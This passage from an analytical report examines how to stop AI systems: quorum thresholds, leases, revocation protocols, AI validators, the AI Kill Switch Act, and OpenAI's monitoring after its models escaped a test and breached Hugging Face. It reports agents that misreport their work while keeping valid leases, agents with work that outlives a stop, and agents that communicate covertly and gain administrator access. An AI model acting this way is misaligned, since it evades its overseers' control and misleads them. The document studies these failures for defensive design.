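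The signing device was a tighter limit. It makes about 20 signatures a second, one at a time, and its software drops requests that have waited longer than a second. In one attempt, about 28 processes had to renew at once, which would take the device about 1.4 seconds. Eight of them paused for about a second although nobody wanted a stop. Metere proposes more devices per machine. Longer signing deadlines would also help, if they fit within the lease.

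In the adversarial tests, every run ended in the outcome Metere had defined beforehand as secure. However, all coordinators and processes ran on a single computer, so the tests didn't include a real network with long delays or partitions. Metere is the sole author and works for the company that sells the signing device. The paper reports no independent replication, though the company has published the core software and the test scripts so others can attempt one.

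Support is stronger for the claim that conflicting entries expose the coordinators who signed both. It follows from the overlap of quorums, and Metere also tested it with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a simplified protocol. The largest check covered about 90 million states. It modeled one log position and two rounds of voting but left out changes of membership, where the live run had failed.

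A lease of this kind also doesn't show whether the AI system is doing its work properly. In one test, each of the 16 agents had to run a simulation and report a pressure. Ten reported a result, and only five of those results were within 1 percent of the value in the agent's own log. All 16 held valid leases throughout, because the coordinators check the device's report, not the agent's work. The supervisor also runs under the same user account as the job it supervises, so it cannot contain a job that takes control of that account. Metere suggests a separate account for sites that need stronger containment, but this requires privileges that the standard installation doesn't need.

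### Work that outlives the agent

Running real agents exposed another fault. When the supervisor paused an agent, the simulation the agent had launched kept running, because the launcher had placed it in a separate session that the pause signal didn't reach. Metere fixed this by having the supervisor signal every process descended from the agent. This fix works on a machine the supervisor controls, but an agent can also hand work to other companies.

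Suppose the AI service asked an outside storage company at 01:50 to copy some files at 06:00. At 02:14, both data centers halt on a valid order. C asks the storage company to cancel the copy, and the company acknowledges the request and revokes the service's access credential. The copy may still run at 06:00 if the scheduler accepted it earlier and doesn't check the credential again.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why an acknowledged cancellation proves so little. Two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, MCP and A2A, treat cancellation as a request that the receiving system tries to honor. This is sensible, since some work is past the point of recall by the time the request arrives. But it means that the acknowledgment reports only that the system has accepted or attempted a cancellation. Other signs of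 success leave similar gaps:

| What C observes | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The provider acknowledges a cancellation | The provider accepted or attempted it | Subtasks and prepared actions may still take effect |
| The agent's process ends | One process has stopped | Work that it handed to others may continue |
| The issuer revokes a credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Derived credentials and work accepted earlier may still be valid |
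| One provider reports no open work | Its own list is empty | A message from another provider may be on its way |

Shutting down everything the agent ever used would go too far. The storage company's copying program may also be working for a hospital under a separate authorization, and it should be able to continue that work. Zhu and Wang therefore define the goal as ending one source of authority. Their protocol works in five steps:

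1. A central record retires the agent's authorization, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each provider installs a fence at the point where it would carry out an action. From then on it rejects any action that depends on the retired authorization.
3. Each provider goes through its open tasks, credentials, timers and reservations. It closes each one or moves it to another authorization that is sufficient by itself.
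4. Each provider signs a certificate listing what it has closed and which messages it has exchanged with other providers.
5. A verifier checks that every registered provider has answered for the same shutdown and that every message sent has a matching receipt.

The fifth step matters because the providers' reports can all be true and still miss a task. One provider may report an empty outbox just before it sends a task, and another may report an empty inbox just before that task arrives.

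The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the retired authorization can no longer cause any new action at the registered providers. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still live, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Running out of time never changes the other two verdicts to "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict doesn't undo earlier actions, so it doesn't bring back files that left before the fence was in place.

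A provider that reports nothing can never support the verdict "quiescent". The storage company may have deleted the copying task or may still run it at six, and C receives the same silence either way, just as East's machine cannot tell Monday night from Tuesday night. Waiting until seven doesn't help, because the task could be set for eight. C needs evidence that differs between the two cases, such as a receipt for the finished task or an expiry date that the provider is known to enforce. The company using the agent therefore has to arrange for such evidence before it lets the agent use a provider.

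The verdict requires an answer from every registered provider, much like a seven-of-seven quorum, so a single provider that fails to answer can block it. Blocking the verdict does less harm than blocking a stop order, because the other providers' fences still work and C loses only the certainty that everything has stopped.

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly returns "quiescent" if the list of providers is complete and their certificates are sound. An unregistered copy of the AI system on a rented server would make the list incomplete.

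They also ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as expected. Two runs that only canceled the work accepted a late action, and so did one that retired the authorization without installing a fence. Two runs with both steps rejected the late action, as did one run with a restart and one with an outdated process. A separately written checking program confirmed all 17 records and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered. These tests involved no outside providers, so they check the protocol's logic but don't show how often real services let late actions through. Repeating them with commercial providers would give much stronger evidence. Both authors work at Accentrust and were testing their own design.

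### AI models as keyholders

AI models are attractive keyholders because they can respond at any hour. They could answer C's request at two in the morning, or review the service before signing each renewal of a lease. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes an architecture that treats unreliable or malicious AI components like Byzantine machines and uses consensus among several components to contain them. The protection depends on how many components go wrong at once.

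He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, examine that dependence. They consider AI validators that vote on a proposed action, and call a validator honest if it follows the voting protocol, which means it signs with its own key, answers on time and never signs two conflicting votes. An honest validator may still approve a harmful action because it misreads the evidence, and several may do so together if they share a model, training data, instructions, tools or sources.

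If AI keyholders approve a needless stop in this way, the stop isn't forged, since honest keyholders signed it. The usual limit on corrupt keyholders therefore doesn't cover it. He and Yu add two more limits:

- e is the largest number of honest validators expected to approve the same wrong action. The true number may exceed e only with a small, stated probability.
- u is the largest number of honest validators expected to provide no usable approval for a right action, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. It also comes with a small probability of being exceeded.

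With b corrupt keyholders, a wrong order can collect up to b + e signatures, and a right one can count on n − b − u. The threshold must lie between them:

b + e + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − b − u,

which requires

n ≥ 2b + e + u + 1.

The earlier formula was n ≥ 2b + c + 1. Absent keyholders now count in u, and shared mistakes add a new term, e. An AI keyholder that might make either mistake counts once in e and once in u, so it raises the minimum n by two, as a corrupt keyholder does.

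The condition that prevents a stop and a restart from both succeeding doesn't need the extra term e. It depends only on who might sign both orders, and a mistaken keyholder still signs only one order per period.

He and Yu illustrate the effect with invented figures for seven validators, one of them corrupt. In the table, the smallest k is for a stop order alone:

| Validators | e | u | Smallest k that prevents a wrong stop | Largest k that lets a right stop through |
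|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Seven from three model families | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

No threshold works for the seven copies. The mixed group can require four or five signatures for a stop order, but it must require five if a restart might conflict with the stop. Treating every mistaken validator as corrupt would also be safe, but the usual condition n ≥ 3(b + e) + 1 would require ten validators for the mixed group.

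Adding more copies of one model doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose a certain kind of log entry misleads every copy into voting to stop wrongly, and appears in one incident in a hundred. If the copies have enough votes to order a stop, the chance of a wrong stop is at least 1 percent per incident, whether there are seven copies or seventy. He and Yu prove this as a general lower bound, similar to the limit that common-cause failures put on redundant sensors.

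They also prove that no rule can guarantee correct decisions from signatures and votes alone. The same seven approvals could come from models that read an accurate incident report or from models misled by a false one, so a machine that counts them has to treat both cases alike. The machine needs further evidence, such as a check by ordinary software or a measured limit on e.

Choosing models from different companies may lower e, but He and Yu insist on measuring the effect. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program sometimes failed together. Different models can also receive the same false evidence, such as a misleading request from C.

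Measuring e is hard because the dangerous cases are rare. If a group of validators approves no wrong stops in 500 independent test cases, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate on such cases is below about 0.6 percent. An attacker can also look for unusual cases that the tests left out. He and Yu suggest that a measurement should typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if a model, its tools or its sources change.

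The theorems are sound under these assumptions, but He and Yu ran no experiment, and nobody can use the theorems to choose k without real values of e and u. Until those values are measured, the company could count all keyholders that run the same model as one party, as it does with A, B and C. Both authors belong to OpenKedge.io, and the paper supports that organization's research program on controlling AI agents.

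### Five simulated validators

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated how shared mistakes weaken a vote. They assume that each of K validators misses a defect with probability p. With probability ρ, a shared blind spot decides for all of them at once, and otherwise they err independently. The chance that all of them miss the defect is then

ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴷ.

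If each validator has a probability p = 0.2 of missing the defect and they share no blind spots, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, this rises to 6.6 percent, and adding two more validators lowers it only to 6.0 percent. The simulation matched the formula, but this confirms only that the software implements the assumed model. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether models from different providers behave this way.

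Their software controls the work of AI coding agents, and its validators vote on whether that work may proceed. A validator can approve, warn or block. A voting rule sets how many approvals are needed, but a single block stops the work regardless of the other votes.

In another simulation, Prifti and colleagues used five validators whose honest members judged correctly 70 percent of the time. They replaced some with validators that always approved, and in separate runs with validators that always blocked:

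| Voting rule | Approvals needed | Bad work that passes when some always approve | Good work refused when one always blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 0.8% with one such validator | 100% |
| Majority | 3 | 2.2% with two | 100% |
| Two-thirds quorum | 4 | 1.2% with two | 100% |
| Unanimous | 5 | 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four | 100% |

The "any" rule lets through little bad work even when one validator always approves, because each of the other four can block it. If each has a 30 percent chance of failing to block bad work, and they err independently, all four fail in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent, of cases, which matches the simulation. If all four always made the same mistakes, bad work would pass in 30 percent of cases.

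The right to block also explains the last column, because one validator that always blocks can stop all good work, however many approvals are required. Stricter voting rules also refuse more good work even when no validator is corrupt. In a simulation with three honest validators who were right only half the time, requiring unanimity let through 1.6 percent of bad work but refused 87.6 percent of good work. Requiring one approval let through 10.5 percent of bad work and refused 52.5 percent of good work.

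These results have different implications for an AI system depending on what its validators vote on. If they vote on stop orders, one validator that always blocks can keep the system running when all the others want to stop it. If they vote on renewing the system's lease, the same validator can stop it alone. A company that wants to avoid both dangers should count objections instead of giving each AI keyholder a veto.

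The first runs of the simulation also exposed a programming error. The software counted warnings as approvals, so all four voting rules behaved identically. Regular drills could reveal a similar fault in a stop quorum.

Prifti and colleagues tested their own software in a simulation and on real programming tasks. On the real tasks, enforcing the process step by step raised the success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points over simply prompting the model. That experiment measured how well agents fixed bugs, so the only evidence on validators that always approve or always block comes from the simulation.

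## How proposed AI stop powers measure up

Current proposals for stopping AI systems rarely specify a threshold. They still determine who has to agree, who can block a stop and what happens when nobody answers, so we can read them as quorum rules.

| Proposal | Who has to agree to a stop | Who can block it | If contact is lost | Deadline for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | One cabinet secretary | The secretary or the developer | The system keeps running | None in hours |
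| OpenAI's response to alerts about its own models | Staff on call, in unstated number | Staff who dismiss the alert or never see it | The activity continues until someone pauses it | About an hour after the monitor picks up a problem |
| AI chips that need an operating license | Whoever issues the licenses | An issuer who keeps renewing, or a thief with the signing key | The chip stops when its license expires | The length of the license |
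| Encrypted AI with a divided key | Enough custodians to make the key unusable | Enough custodians to keep using it | The AI gets no readable input | None stated |

### One secretary decides and one company obeys

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order AI companies to restrict or shut down their systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, or causing at least ten deaths through unintended conduct.

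Before deciding, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither would have a vote. The secretary could order a stop over both advisers' objections or refuse one that both wanted. The decision therefore has n = 1 and k = 1, so a corrupt secretary could forge a stop and an absent one could block it.

If instead any two of the three officials could order a stop, the chance of a forged stop would fall from 1 percent to 0.03 percent, and the chance that absences block a stop would fall from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. These figures use the reliability model's assumptions that each keyholder has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and a 10 percent chance of being absent. They also assume that the officials are independent. But the president appoints all three and can dismiss them, so they may count as one party, like A, B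 and C, when the White House wants a particular outcome. Adding a judge would probably give more protection than adding another cabinet member.

The developer would then carry out the order. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would get no switch of its own and no access to the company's servers. A stop therefore requires both a decision and its execution. If the secretary is available 90 percent of the time and the developer succeeds in 90 percent of cases, the chance of a stop is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. The two-of-three vote raises it to 0.972 × 0.9 = 87 percent, and no voting rule can raise it above the developer's 90 percent.

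A developer that disobeys an emergency order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The attorney general could also take the developer to court. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI system takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might choose to pay the fine for a while rather than obey the order.

The bill sets no fixed deadline for the halt. The developer must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The secretary could presumably set a deadline in the order. But the order may come late, because companies have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

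An order stays in force while the company seeks reconsideration. The company has 48 hours to ask, and if the secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request counts as denied and the stop continues. A mistaken stop could therefore last a week before the company gets any answer, even a denial by default. The company could also ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill gives orders no expiry date and includes no procedure for lifting them, so the restart threshold is unknown.

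The American AI Security Act, a separate bill on reviewing models before release, has the opposite default. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the review deadline.

After the company confirms a halt, the department must verify it through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This is much better evidence than the confirmation alone. However, the inspectors could miss tasks that the AI system had handed to other companies, and the bill doesn't mention such tasks.

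A false stop would do less harm if the department started with a milder measure. The secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable a single capability or move dependent services to a backup. Hospitals that rely on the system might benefit more from a working backup than from a second signature on the order.

### What a higher threshold could fix

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way of shutting down their systems, even though these systems increasingly take actions instead of just answering questions.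 Moran says that AI should keep advancing but that people must remain able to control it. In a press release from Lieu's office, a supporter praises the two for acting before a crisis forces a decision.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model.

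Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would trigger a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

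A higher threshold would reduce the risk of misuse if the added signers are independent of the first. It would also prevent a stop based on a mistake that only one official makes, but not one based on a false report that misleads them all. Thierer's worries about speed and about companies doing the minimum would remain, and the law would still have to define what justifies a stop.

Other stop powers also rest with a single authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover unreleased models and allow a stop before any harm, but would leave more to one person's judgment. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to have a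 general-purpose model taken off the market, according to The Next Web (2026).

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would spread the power to stop more widely within a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Stopping would be easier than going further, because either technical staff or leadership could start an emergency pause, while training a new model would need a board's approval.

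The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk's tracking page for the bill, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress but may favor a different bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author.

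### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has changed its procedure since the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The target is therefore a pause about an hour after detection. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

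Responders are supposed to halt the activity when in doubt, whereas a plain stop quorum keeps the system running. But people still have to halt it, and OpenAI describes no automatic pause if nobody answers the page. The activity would therefore continue if all the responders were asleep. A lease could prevent this by halting the activity after 30 minutes unless a responder signed a statement that the alert was false.

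It is also unclear how many people have to agree. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but doesn't say who those people are. If any one responder can dismiss an alert, one mistaken or corrupt responder can block a stop.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate comes from a test that OpenAI ran itself in hindsight, after its investigators had used what they learned from the incident to improve their monitoring techniques.

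The real delay was much longer than an hour. An agent gained unintended internet access on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, 54 days after the agent gained access. The monitors were not running on those evaluations, and the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize the agents were communicating through a message board. Changing a threshold would not have fixed either problem. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which might have let them interfere with software meant to halt them.

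OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes automated stops for customers of its model Astra. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that may be unauthorized. The company concedes that they will sometimes stop legitimate work but doesn't say how often. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may have to review the action before the task continues, so the person approving the restart may be the one who most wants the task finished.

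Whether an automatic stop is available also depends on how a customer's software connects to the model. According to OpenAI's developer page *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can block a conversation through the Responses interface only if the requests use one of three features that let it recognize a continuing conversation. Without one of these features, it can alert the customer but not block the conversation. The system doesn't cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface.

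OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. On September 2, the company told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, replied that OpenAI had not said whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence. Automation would remove the delay caused by sleeping responders. But a single automated monitor is again a rule with k = 1, so the activity continues if the monitor misses a problem and halts if it raises a false alarm.

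### Licensed chips and divided keys

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that need a regularly renewed license to operate. The hardware enforces this lease, so a chip whose connection is cut still stops when its license lapses. The seven keyholders' orders to East and West cannot reach a copy of the AI system on a rented server, but a lapsed license could stop that copy if the server uses these chips.

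After the issuer stops renewing a chip's license, the chip can keep running until the license expires, which could take up to 30 days if licenses last 30 days. That may be acceptable for a chip that smugglers have taken abroad, but it is too slow for an emergency. Ten-minute licenses would stop chips faster, but an outage at the issuer could then halt every licensed chip within ten minutes. Withholding a license also stops everything the chip is running, including work for hospitals.

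If the issuer has a single signing key, a thief who copies it can keep any chip running, and if the issuer loses it, all the chips eventually stop. The 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches recommends a quorum of license signers, which would reduce both dangers, but choosing its size involves the same trade-off as for any other lease.

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an online forum post, proposes running an AI entirely on encrypted data, using fully homomorphic encryption, and dividing the key among n custodians. At least m of them would have to use their pieces of the key before anyone could send the AI a readable question or read its answer. If custodians noticed dangerous behavior, they would make the key unusable by destroying at least n − m + 1 pieces.

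With n = 7 and m = 5, three custodians can stop the AI even if the other four are corrupt and secretly keep their pieces. But every stop is permanent, because the four remaining pieces are useless, and three corrupt or careless custodians are enough to cause a false stop.

The post describes the trade-off as more keys for security and fewer for usability. More precisely, requiring more keys (a larger m) makes unauthorized use harder, while adding custodians without raising m gives thieves more targets. The post also acknowledges that the encryption would require enormous computing power and that every question and answer would have to pass through the custodians. At 100 questions a second, five custodians would together have to supply 500 pieces a second for the questions alone.

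Commenters objected that people have to read the decrypted output, so the AI could still persuade or threaten them. One added that a physical switch with several keys would achieve nearly the same thing. The author agreed that people are the weakest point but said that thieves couldn't use a stolen copy of the AI without the key. The post reports no prototype.

### A design for seven keyholders

The company with seven keyholders can combine stop orders, restart orders and a lease. Suppose it makes four demands:

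- The rules must work with one corrupt keyholder, plus two absent ones when a stop is needed and one absent when a restart is needed.
- A stop and a restart must never both collect enough signatures in the same period.
- East must halt within 15 minutes of a completed stop order, even if someone cuts its link.
- East must keep running through an accidental link failure of up to 10 minutes.

At night, 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 honest keyholders can sign, so the stop threshold s can be at most 4. By day, 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 can sign, so the restart threshold r can be at most 5. The overlap rule requires s + r ≥ 7 + 1 + 1 = 9, so s must be 4 and r must be 5.

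Each lease renewal also gives permission to run, so it needs five signatures to ensure that its signers and those of any stop have an honest keyholder in common. Each keyholder's software renews automatically until its owner signs a stop order. At least three of the four people who sign a stop are honest, so at most four keyholders continue to renew, one too few. In normal operation, the lease survives even if one keyholder refuses to renew and another's software is offline.

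To find the lease length L, assume as before that halting takes 5 seconds and that East's clock loses at most one second in 10,000. The deadline of 900 seconds then requires

L / (1 − 0.0001) + 5 ≤ 900,

so L can be at most 894 seconds. If East renews whenever a tenth of the lease has passed, at least nine tenths remain when the link fails. Surviving a ten-minute failure therefore requires 0.9L ≥ 600, or at least 667 seconds. A lease of 13 minutes, or 780 seconds, fits both limits. East then halts within about 785 seconds of a stop order even if the link is down, and survives a failure of 702 seconds. When the link works, the order halts East in about seven seconds.

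If a second keyholder were corrupt, s could be at most 3 and r at most 4, but their sum would have to be at least 10, so no thresholds would work for seven keyholders. Ten keyholders would be enough, with six signatures to stop and seven to restart. If F counts as corrupt along with D, the company faced this problem on the night of the alarm. Seven keyholders are also too few if the chief executive can direct A, B and C, because there are then only five independent parties and seven are needed.

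More keyholders don't help if the company instead asks East to survive longer link failures. With one corrupt keyholder and the same 15-minute deadline, the lease still cannot exceed 894 seconds:

| Link failure East must survive | Shortest lease if East renews every tenth of a lease | Shortest lease if East renews every hundredth of a lease |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 667 seconds | 606 seconds |
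| 13 minutes | 867 seconds | 788 seconds |
| 14 minutes | 933 seconds | 848 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 seconds | 909 seconds |

At 14 minutes, the design works only if East renews more often, and at 15 minutes no renewal rate is enough. If the link fails just as the keyholders complete a stop order, East has to keep running for 15 minutes in case the failure is an accident, and halt within the same 15 minutes in case there is an order it cannot receive. The company has to either allow more time for the halt or accept that some accidental link failures will shut down the service.
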